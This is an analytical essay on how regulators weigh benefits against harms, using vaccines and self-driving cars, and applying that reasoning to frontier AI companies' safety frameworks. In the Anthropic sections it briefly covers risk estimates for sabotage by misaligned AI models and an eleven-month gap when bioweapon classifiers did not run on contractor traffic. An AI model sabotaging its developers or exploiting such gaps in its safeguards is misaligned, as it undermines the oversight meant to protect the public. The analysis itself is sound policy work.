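Some benefits are also more certain than others. Suppose trials have shown that the model prevents 50 deaths a year. The other 100 prevented deaths come from the developer's estimate that the model has a 1-in-4 chance of leading to a drug that would prevent 400. Counting only the proven benefit lowers the ratio to 2.5. Oil & Gas UK wants conservative assessments where the consequences could be severe, so that uncertainty is unlikely to lead to a less safe choice. For a deployment decision, that means using low estimates of benefit and high estimates of harm.

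It would be unfair to exclude every speculative benefit while counting speculative harms, such as a 1-in-50 chance of a failure that kills 1,000 people. But one reason to be stricter about benefits is that the developer profits from the launch and usually supplies the estimate. An approver could accept the drug forecast only from someone independent, or count it at a discount fixed in advance.

Some benefits would occur even if the developer did not launch its model. Suppose the model would save 150 patients and kill 20, but a rival is about to launch an equally good one. If the developer stayed out of the market, the rival's model would save 90 of those 150 patients and kill 12 of those 20. The developer's launch therefore saves only 60 more patients and kills 8 more.

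| What the developer counts | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benefits and all harms | 150 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Additional benefits and additional harms | 60 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Additional benefits, but all harms | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| All benefits, but additional harms | 150 | 8 | 18.8 |

Because the rival is equally good, the ratio is 7.5 whenever the developer counts benefits and harms the same way, though the net gain from its launch falls from 130 lives to 52 once the rival is taken into account. A developer that counts every life its model saves but only its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what rivals would cause, gets a ratio of 18.8 and passes at a multiplier of 10. HSE required companies to evaluate every option against the same baseline, which would rule out comparing total benefits with marginal harms, or marginal benefits with total harms.

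## The ratios demanded of vaccines and self-driving cars

Officials who approve vaccines and self-driving cars rarely state a benefit multiplier, but outsiders can sometimes infer one from their decisions. If a regulator accepts a product that prevents ten injuries for each one it causes, and refuses another that prevents three, its multiplier is between 3 and 10. This inference works only if the ratio explains why the regulator treated the two products differently.

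### RotaShield and its successors

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against it. By the following July, doctors had reported 15 vaccinated babies with intussusception, a blockage in which the bowel folds in on itself, according to *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, a notice from CDC, the American public health agency. CDC advised doctors to pause vaccinations with RotaShield. In October CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation for the vaccine, and the manufacturer took it off the market.

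CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives the estimated harm as one or two extra cases of intussusception for every 10,000 babies vaccinated. Rotavirus was then putting roughly 50,000 American children in hospital each year, or about 125 for every 10,000 of the year's 4 million or so births. If the vaccine had prevented only half of those hospital stays, it would have prevented about 62 for every one or two cases of intussusception, a ratio of between 31 and 62.

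The ratio is much lower for deaths, because American hospitals could treat nearly every child with rotavirus. The disease killed perhaps 20 to 40 children a year, so on the same assumption the vaccine would have prevented 10 to 20 deaths. Vaccinating every baby would have caused 400 to 800 cases of intussusception a year. If one case in 100 were fatal, 4 to 8 children would have died, giving a ratio between 1.3 and 5. The withdrawal therefore implies a multiplier of at least 31 if officials were counting hospital cases, but possibly less than 2 if they were counting deaths.

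CDC told the public that when a vaccine turns out to have a serious side effect, officials may withdraw it "in spite of the beneficial effect". It did not justify the decision with a ratio. Parents could not switch to another vaccine. According to CDC, its advisers recommended a new one in February 2006, more than six years later. On the assumptions above, going without a vaccine for those six years led to about 150,000 more hospital stays and between 2,400 and 4,800 fewer cases of intussusception.

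The balance was different in poorer countries, where rotavirus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year. Suppose one child in 300 died of it. A vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would save about 17 children in every 10,000, so the ratio would be above 8 even if every extra case of intussusception were fatal. But once the manufacturer had withdrawn RotaShield, the American decision in effect applied to those countries too.

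The companies behind the next two vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 babies, largely to look for intussusception, and found no increase. After years of wider use, researchers found a small increase of roughly 1 to 5 cases per 100,000 babies, but American officials kept both vaccines. With the same assumed benefit, the ratio for hospital cases is between 125 and 625, so the American multiplier might be around 100. However, the vaccines had already sharply reduced hospital admissions by the time researchers detected the risk, so officials were weighing that risk against an observed benefit. RotaShield, in contrast, had been in use for less than a year.

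### Britain's age limits on the AstraZeneca vaccine

In early 2021 British doctors began to report rare blood clots with low platelet counts in people who had received AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine. Public Health Wales put the rate at 10.5 per million doses and the fatality rate at 20%, which implies about two deaths per million doses. The risk was higher in younger people, who were also the least likely to become seriously ill from Covid.

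The first three columns of figures below are taken or directly derived from the Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), a set of slides by Cambridge statisticians. They are per 100,000 people over 16 weeks, at roughly the infection level of March 2021. The last column divides the harm by the admissions prevented each week, to show how long someone could wait for a vaccine without this side effect before waiting became more dangerous than taking this one.

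| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented | Serious harms from the vaccine | Ratio | Break-even wait, in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 22 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 26 | 0.6 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 71 | 0.2 |

On 7 April the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), the government's vaccine advisers, said that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine if one was available. The ratio for that group was below 1, so the vaccine would have failed under any multiplier. A month later, JCVI's *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) raised the age limit to 40.

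In the April figures, the ratio for people in their thirties was 3.4, and JCVI was then content for them to have the vaccine. After that, doctors reported more cases of the side effect, which made the risk at each age clearer, and infections fell, as the Winton Centre noted when it marked its figures as out of date. Fewer infections reduce the benefit of a vaccine but not its side effects. If infections had halved, the ratio would have been 1.7 for people in their thirties and 5.7 for people in their forties, and a limit at 40 would imply a multiplier between the two.

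That reading leaves out the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which Britain also had. Birmingham City Council's *COVID-19 vaccination question and answers including under 40s* (2021) gives JCVI's position that, for people aged 30 to 39, any of the British vaccines was always better than none. If AstraZeneca's had been the only one, JCVI's reasoning would have supported using it at a ratio only slightly above 1. But the choice was between an AstraZeneca dose now and another vaccine soon. At March infection levels, a 35-year-old would do better to wait up to about five weeks for another vaccine, while a 65-year-old should not wait even two days. A committee with a multiplier of 1 could therefore have set very similar age limits.

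The table treats a clot and an admission to intensive care as equally bad, and it leaves out the protection that vaccinated people give to others. The Winton Centre also pointed out that vaccine harms can feel especially acute because people are healthy when they get vaccinated.

Ordinary people can be stricter than JCVI was. In an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of being ineffective to one with a 1% chance of being ineffective and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Per 10,000 people, the second vaccine would protect 100 more and harm one. If a tenth of those 100 would otherwise have caught the disease, participants were turning down a ratio of 10 cases prevented to one person harmed. Koehler and Gershoff call this betrayal aversion, an especially strong dislike of being hurt by something meant to protect.

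### How much safer people want self-driving cars to be

Safety comparisons are easy to convert into benefit multipliers. If self-driving cars cause 20 deaths where human drivers would have caused 100, they are five times as safe, and the ratio of deaths prevented (100) to deaths caused (20) is also 5. The ratio is 1.1 for cars that are 10% safer than human drivers, 2 for cars that are 50% safer, 4 for 75% and 10 for 90%.

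Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. About half judged the risks of traffic with human drivers, and the rest judged the risks of traffic with self-driving cars. Each person saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said how easy each was to accept. Half of the first group accepted 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human drivers, but the rate had to fall to 0.5 before half of the second group accepted it from self-driving cars.

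Across different levels of acceptance, the ratio averaged 4.7 in China. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent put the same questions to 549 South Koreans, and the ratio averaged 5.5. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea.

These answers are a poor guide to how much risk people tolerate in absolute terms. The real death rate on Chinese roads was about 188 per million, about 90 times the rate that half of the participants accepted from human drivers. A government that enforced the stated limit would have to ban ordinary cars. The ratio between the two groups' answers is more useful, because both groups probably understated the risk they tolerate in the same way.

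In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. The students accepted less risk from the self-driving car, seemingly because they trusted it less rather than because they felt more fear or dread. A good safety record might therefore lower the ratio that people demand.

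Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average human a driver would have to be before they would accept a ride. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver working for Uber or Lyft. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, partly because people overrated their own driving. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and someone who believes this has little reason to let a car drive them if it would avoid only 10%.

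The 1,925 participants in a later experiment wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Half of them first read about people's tendency to overrate themselves. That half then rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower and demanded less safety from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars. These percentiles can't be converted into a multiplier, because a car safer than 79% of drivers could have slightly fewer crashes than most of them or hardly any crashes at all.

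Whether to ride in self-driving cars is also a different question from whether regulators should allow them. An exceptionally good driver can sensibly refuse a car that is 10% safer than the average driver and still want drunk drivers to use one.

### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy institute, estimated the harm a strict standard would do. They modelled American road deaths under a policy that allows self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, and under policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. These thresholds correspond to benefit multipliers of about 1.1, 4 and 10.

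Waiting to introduce self-driving cars did not reduce deaths in the long run under any of the conditions tested. At best, the number of deaths was similar, and at worst, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that introducing the cars early also led to fewer deaths over 15 years in nearly all conditions.

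About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. If cars that were 10% safer had done half the driving, they would have saved about 1,850 lives that year. A regulator with a multiplier of 4 would have kept those cars off the road and saved none of those lives. The delay would also have slowed learning, since developers use data from cars on real roads to improve them.

Both groups of survey researchers doubt that early release would go so smoothly. Cars that are 10% safer would still crash very often, and Shariff and colleagues warn that early accidents could make people reluctant to use them for a long time. If so, releasing the cars at a ratio of 1.1 could delay when most people switch, which is a reason to demand a higher ratio. The right figure depends on how the public reacts to accidents, which neither the surveys nor RAND's model establishes.

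### Britain's standard

In Britain, section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer with them than without them. The standard does not include a number.

The second aim is a multiplier of just over 1. The first is stricter, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful and competent drivers had half as many crashes as the average, the first aim would be a multiplier of 2, though nobody has measured the real figure.

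In June 2026 the government proposed setting the standard at this minimum (Department for Transport, *Automated Vehicles*, 2026). It argued that a higher standard would delay cars that could save lives. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions, because small British trials could not produce enough data to test one. Officials will instead look at behaviour, such as how a car anticipates hazards. However, the department cites a study by the consultancy DG Cities which found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support.

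Under one draft principle, self-driving cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, so a developer could not justify many more cyclists' deaths by pointing to the passengers its cars had saved.

### What the crash data show

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, publishes the largest set of results. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death. Its cars had about three, which is 95% fewer, so the ratio of human to Waymo crashes is about 19. Two more such crashes by Waymo's cars would have cut the ratio to about 12.

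Earlier figures were lower, at 85% fewer over 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and 92% fewer by the end of that year. For crashes causing any injury, which are much more common, the ratio is 5.6, though it varies widely between cities.

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 10 |
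| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 6.2 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 2.9 |

A regulator using a multiplier of 5 would allow the cars in San Francisco and ban them in Phoenix, although they injure people less often in Phoenix. The ratio is lower in Phoenix because human drivers crash less often there. A fixed multiplier makes a technology's approval depend on how much harm occurs without it. That is reasonable up to a point, but banning the cars in Phoenix would lead to more than three times as many injury crashes over the same miles.

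The company made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires and outsiders can check. The comparisons exclude motorways and cover cities with little snow. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. These reductions give ratios of about 12 and 10.

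Nobody can yet calculate the ratio for deaths, which is what the surveys in China and South Korea asked about most directly. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the whole distance Waymo has driven. With numbers that small, a single death could change the ratio a great deal. Blame is also not always clear, and Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after another car hit him and threw him into a Waymo, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports.

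Waymo's good ratio has not exempted it from regulatory scrutiny. In November 2026 the American road safety agency opened an inquiry into whether 2,895 of its cars were still driving past stopped school buses after a software recall meant to prevent it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo had reported no collisions from the fault. The agency treated it as a defect to correct regardless of the cars' overall record, much as a British inspector would under ALARP.

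### How far the comparison extends to AI

The medical AI model in the earlier example resembles these cases if its 20 deaths a year happen one at a time. Researchers could compare its patients with doctors' patients, as Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. They would need to know how many people used it as well as how many it harmed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars in California, where the number of reported incidents was roughly flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though neither trend was statistically significant. Chatbot developers know how many people use their chatbots, but outsiders often don't.

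Trials work for harms that are fairly common. If nothing goes wrong in n cases, we can be 95% confident that the true risk is below 3 in n. About 30,000 vaccinated babies with no cases of intussusception would therefore rule out a risk above 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level, and the trials of RotaShield's successors were about that size. This rule is impractical for the version of the medical model that has a 1-in-50 chance each year of killing 1,000 people at once, because it would take 150 years without a disaster to show that the risk was below that level.

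Officials could also stop the exposure. Most of RotaShield's added risk came within about a week of the first dose, so pausing the vaccine ended nearly all of that risk within weeks. A developer can switch off a medical model running on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or weapon instructions that someone has read.

The case for waiting is weaker for a model that its developer can withdraw than it was for the AstraZeneca vaccine. A person who takes a dose cannot later exchange it for a safer one, so a safer vaccine five weeks away was a reason to hold off. A hospital can use the medical model now, save a net 130 lives a year, and replace it when a better one arrives. Replacing the model would not help if the harm were a single, irreversible disaster.

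## How frontier AI companies and regulators weigh benefits now

A frontier AI developer usually judges its own models under a safety framework it wrote, whereas vaccine committees and transport departments are separate from the companies whose products they judge. Anthropic's framework requires an explicit comparison of benefits with risks, so it is a good place to look for a benefit multiplier.

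### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Benefits played little part in the first version of Anthropic's policy. As Williams and Freund recount, the policy set out the safeguards that each level of capability required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

Anthropic dropped that approach in version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations if its rivals do not. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times.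 Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as the latest on an Anthropic web page updated on 2 December.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company estimates the risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat, then gives an overall assessment. The report ends with a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.

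The policy requires Anthropic to give reasons, but it does not say how far the benefits must exceed the risks, how to measure them, or what the company must do if the benefits fall short. The medical AI model from the earlier example would fail a test with a multiplier of 10, but it would meet this requirement if Anthropic gave its reasons.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and the plans that depend on it. They then share the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors. Normally neither body has to approve it.

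### When the argument depends on rivals

The procedure is stricter when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other developers already create. If it finds that the absolute risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on this ground, its report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
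- how that comparison affected the risk assessment
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or developing more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

Extra scrutiny makes sense here, because counting all the benefits but only the marginal risk inflates the ratio of benefit to risk, as it did for the medical model. Anthropic's policy does not rule out this mismatch. It also lets the company decide whether rivals played a "major" role in its argument or only a partial one, and only a major role requires the two extra approvals.

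Outsiders can criticise a report but cannot block a model. The policy requires an external review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the report's conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request one. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees the full report, except for anything the company must withhold for legal reasons.

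Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

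Neither promise makes an exception for a model with large benefits. Anthropic therefore weighs benefits when rivals are close and unsafe, but not when it is clearly ahead. A fixed multiplier would not distinguish these cases, since an equally good rival did not change the medical model's ratio.

### Which benefits the Risk Reports counted

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, rated each threat in words. The table compares these ratings with those for August, as summarised by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

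| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or other serious misbehaviour by AI models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Chemical and biological weapons of known kinds | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

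Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition. The definitions matter because a low probability of an enormous harm can still be a large expected harm. If "low" meant a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 100 million people, the expected harm would be 10,000 deaths a year. The benefits would then have to be worth more than 10,000 lives a year at a multiplier of 1, and more than 100,000 at a multiplier of 10.

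In February, Anthropic counted only the benefits it provides beyond those of the industry as a whole, and put them in three groups. The first was work on especially beneficial uses, such as discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits and tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in four weeks. The second was developing safety practices that other companies could copy. The third was informing governments and the public about AI, which included supporting SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

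Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do such things. It did not say by what margin the work passed, and it did not estimate the total benefits or the total harm. It added that the discussion of benefits might have to play a larger role if the risks rose.

Leaving out benefits that rivals would supply anyway is a cautious choice. The like-for-like comparison is between the remaining benefits and Anthropic's marginal risk, and comparing them with the absolute risk would be stricter still. Anthropic assesses both kinds of risk for each threat but doesn't say which one it compared with the benefits.

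Anthropic also admits that its success may speed up rivals, who can train on its models' answers, pick up its ideas or attract more investment. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research and regulation, but Anthropic thinks it might also reduce some risks, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The company could not say whether the overall effect was good or bad, and called it a caveat to its conclusions. The effect is large enough that it could change the result of the cost-benefit test, so the test's reliability depends on the accuracy of Anthropic's guess about it.

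In an August report, Anthropic again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test. The benefits Mowshowitz lists from the report include delaying the release of a powerful model, supporting safety laws, refusing some surveillance and weapons work, publishing information about risks and maintaining robust safeguards. He sees some merit in several of these but thinks Anthropic cannot be objective about the conclusion.

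A developer that counts its own safeguards as a benefit can also count them twice. Suppose the medical model would kill 100 people a year without safeguards and kills 20 with them. Using 20 deaths as the harm already accounts for the safeguards. If the developer also adds the 80 avoided deaths to the 150 lives saved, the ratio of benefit to harm rises from 7.5 to 11.5, and the model passes at a multiplier of 10. Lives saved because a rival copied the safeguards would be an additional benefit.

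Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more concrete examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write its situation reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. Security teams have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These figures measure activity, so to use the second in a benefit test, an analyst would need to know how many of the flaws attackers would have exploited, how much damage that would have done, and how many the teams would have found with another company's model.

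### The filters that were off for eleven months

The August report also showed how an estimate of harm can go wrong. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz explains that the traffic was labeled as internal use.

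The gap was already about nine months old when Anthropic published its February report. That report listed the filters and the manual vetting of users exempt from them among the main protections against weapons of known kinds. In its August chapter on these weapons, Anthropic changed February's rating from "very low" to "low". Its main worry about the gap was that there might be other gaps like it.

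A small gap in a filter's coverage can make the harm much greater than estimated when the filter otherwise works well. For example, if a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks and the developer assumes that it covers all traffic, the developer would expect 1 dangerous request in 100 to get through. If 2% of traffic bypasses the filter, about 3 in 100 would get through, and the harm would be roughly three times the estimate. A benefit-to-harm ratio calculated as 20 would actually be 6.7, so the model would fail a multiplier of 10 that it had seemed to pass. If the filter stopped 99.9% of the dangerous requests it checked, the same gap would make the harm 21 times the estimate.

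The example assumes that dangerous requests are as common in the unfiltered traffic as elsewhere. Contractors hired to rate answers are probably less likely than other users to be planning an attack, so the real effect may have been small. But Anthropic apparently did not know about the gap in February, so it could not have allowed for it then. One argument for a multiplier well above 1 is that it leaves room for such mistakes.

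Anthropic made a similar allowance informally when it raised its risk rating for misaligned models. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents.

### How uncertain the harm is

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides the danger from misaligned models into known and unknown kinds of misalignment. For each kind, Anthropic treats the risk as a product:

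*risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

This is the expected-harm calculation with a term added for safeguards. Mowshowitz accepts that it is true by definition but doesn't know how anyone could measure the terms.

Anthropic did give figures for novel biological weapons. By one account, it broke the danger into three steps. The last two rows below come from multiplying the company's figures.

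| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A given group or state tries to develop such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses the weapon, or it escapes, within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one group or state | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten groups or states | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The last row matches the range Mowshowitz reports for the overall risk, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The high estimate is 400 times the low one. He thinks even the high estimate is too low, partly because dangerous organisms have escaped by accident before.

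Anthropic also wrote that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid could imply expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If we take that as $200 billion, the high estimate implies about $40 billion a year and the low one about $100 million. These figures cover the whole danger, but only the harm that a particular model adds should count against it, and that is even harder to estimate.

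As in the explosion example, this uncertainty matters far more than the choice between a multiplier of 2 and one of 10. A developer that uses its low estimate with a strict multiplier would demand far smaller benefits than one that uses its high estimate with a multiplier of 1.

The evidence about automated research is also weak. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February assessment. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. By August, Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased internal model, "Model 2", than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger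 "Model 2"* (2026).

Outside reviewers had limited influence on the August report. When it was published, the Trust had not used its power to request an external review, but METR had access to a private version and other unpublished data when it examined the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

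### What happens above the highest threshold

Anthropic's policy requires its strongest precautions at the threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if AI progress is, or seems likely to become, twice as fast as would be expected without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

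On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

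Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models for dangerous goals and publish the results for external review. It recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that even the best-funded attackers, malicious employees and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in situations that its specific promises don't cover.

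Anthropic has also changed the definition of the threshold twice since February. In July it added that the threshold does not apply if progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company's reason was that steady progress makes runaway acceleration less likely. Mowshowitz expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold, but he also expects them to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He argues that they should honour their thresholds anyway, because commitments are meant to hold when they become inconvenient.

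Other developers' frameworks have relied more on fixed limits. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capabilities, and during development as well for a model with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI said it would halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified sufficient safeguards. Large benefits could not make up for missing safeguards. But OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

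The limits have affected OpenAI's releases. In August 2026 the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a requirement for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

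Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, the company would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and would stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the second test one of marginal risk, because a model that offers no more than its rivals already do would not meet it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published the same month, required senior staff to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level. The company warned that its adoption of these procedures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

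None of these three policies from 2025 contained a benefit multiplier. Benefits needed no special justification below the limits and could not justify an exemption above them. The policies allowed the rules to be loosened mainly in response to competition. Leaving benefits out makes the policies easier to check than Anthropic's risk-benefit determination, but a model that would prevent 15,000 deaths a year faces the same limit as one that writes advertisements.

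### The European safety margin

The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also sets limits on risk. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Under its chapter on safety and security, a developer must define "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer can define other criteria. It must explain how it uses the tiers or criteria to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may proceed only if they are, and otherwise must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

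The developer must also include a safety margin that allows for three kinds of error. The model may become more capable after testing. The tests may have missed something, for example because the testers did not draw out the model's full abilities. Safeguards may fail, and the Code specifically mentions ones that have been circumvented or deactivated. Anthropic's missing filters are close to that last case. The Code gives no number for the margin, only requiring it to be appropriate to the risk.

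A safety margin does a different job from a benefit multiplier. With H, B and k as before, let L be the highest acceptable harm and m the safety margin:

*Safety margin: accept the model only if m × H < L.*

*Benefit multiplier: accept the model only if B > k × H.*

Suppose a regulator sets L at 100 expected deaths a year, and both m and k are 10.

| Model | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Safety margin of 10 | Benefit multiplier of 10 |
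|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 20 | 150 | Fails (200 is above 100) | Fails (150 is below 200) |
| Much more useful model | 20 | 15,000 | Fails (200 is above 100) | Passes (15,000 is above 200) |
| Safer but less useful model | 1 | 5 | Passes (10 is below 100) | Fails (5 is below 10) |

The safety margin excludes the second model even though it would save a net 14,980 lives a year, and the benefit multiplier excludes the third even though it does very little harm and saves four more people than it kills. A regulator that wants to cap the danger from any one model needs a limit with a margin, because a benefit multiplier allows any amount of harm if the benefits are large enough.

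A regulator could use both tests, but if both numbers allow for poor estimates, it counts the same caution twice.

### Whether developers should weigh benefits at all

Combining thresholds with ALARP is one way to limit risk while still considering benefits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies first decide what level of risk is acceptable, use that level to work out which capabilities are too dangerous without further safeguards, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds for decisions. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level. A regulator can consider the benefits of AI when setting it, so the developer need not raise them again for each model.

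ALARP would then apply below the limit. With thresholds alone, a developer has no reason to reduce the risk further once its model is just inside the limit. Under ALARP, the medical model's £5 million safeguard would be compulsory whether the model's risk was above or below the threshold. But the cost test needs an estimate of how much risk the safeguard removes, and for biological weapons that estimate could be uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

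Anthropic's chief executive also prefers to ask how much the risk can be reduced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, as if the chance of disaster were fixed, is "fundamentally the wrong way" to look at AI. He argues that developers and governments can change the size of the risk, so the question is also how to build AI. This is close to the reasoning behind ALARP, and it is a good reason to consider safeguards before calculating a ratio. But someone still has to decide whether to accept the remaining harm, and Anthropic's own policy calls for that judgement in every Risk Report.

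A stricter approach leaves benefits out of the decision until someone can measure them. Anthropic's list of benefits mixes discounts, research tools and political advocacy, which have no common unit. A limit on risk avoids this problem because it requires only an estimate of harm.

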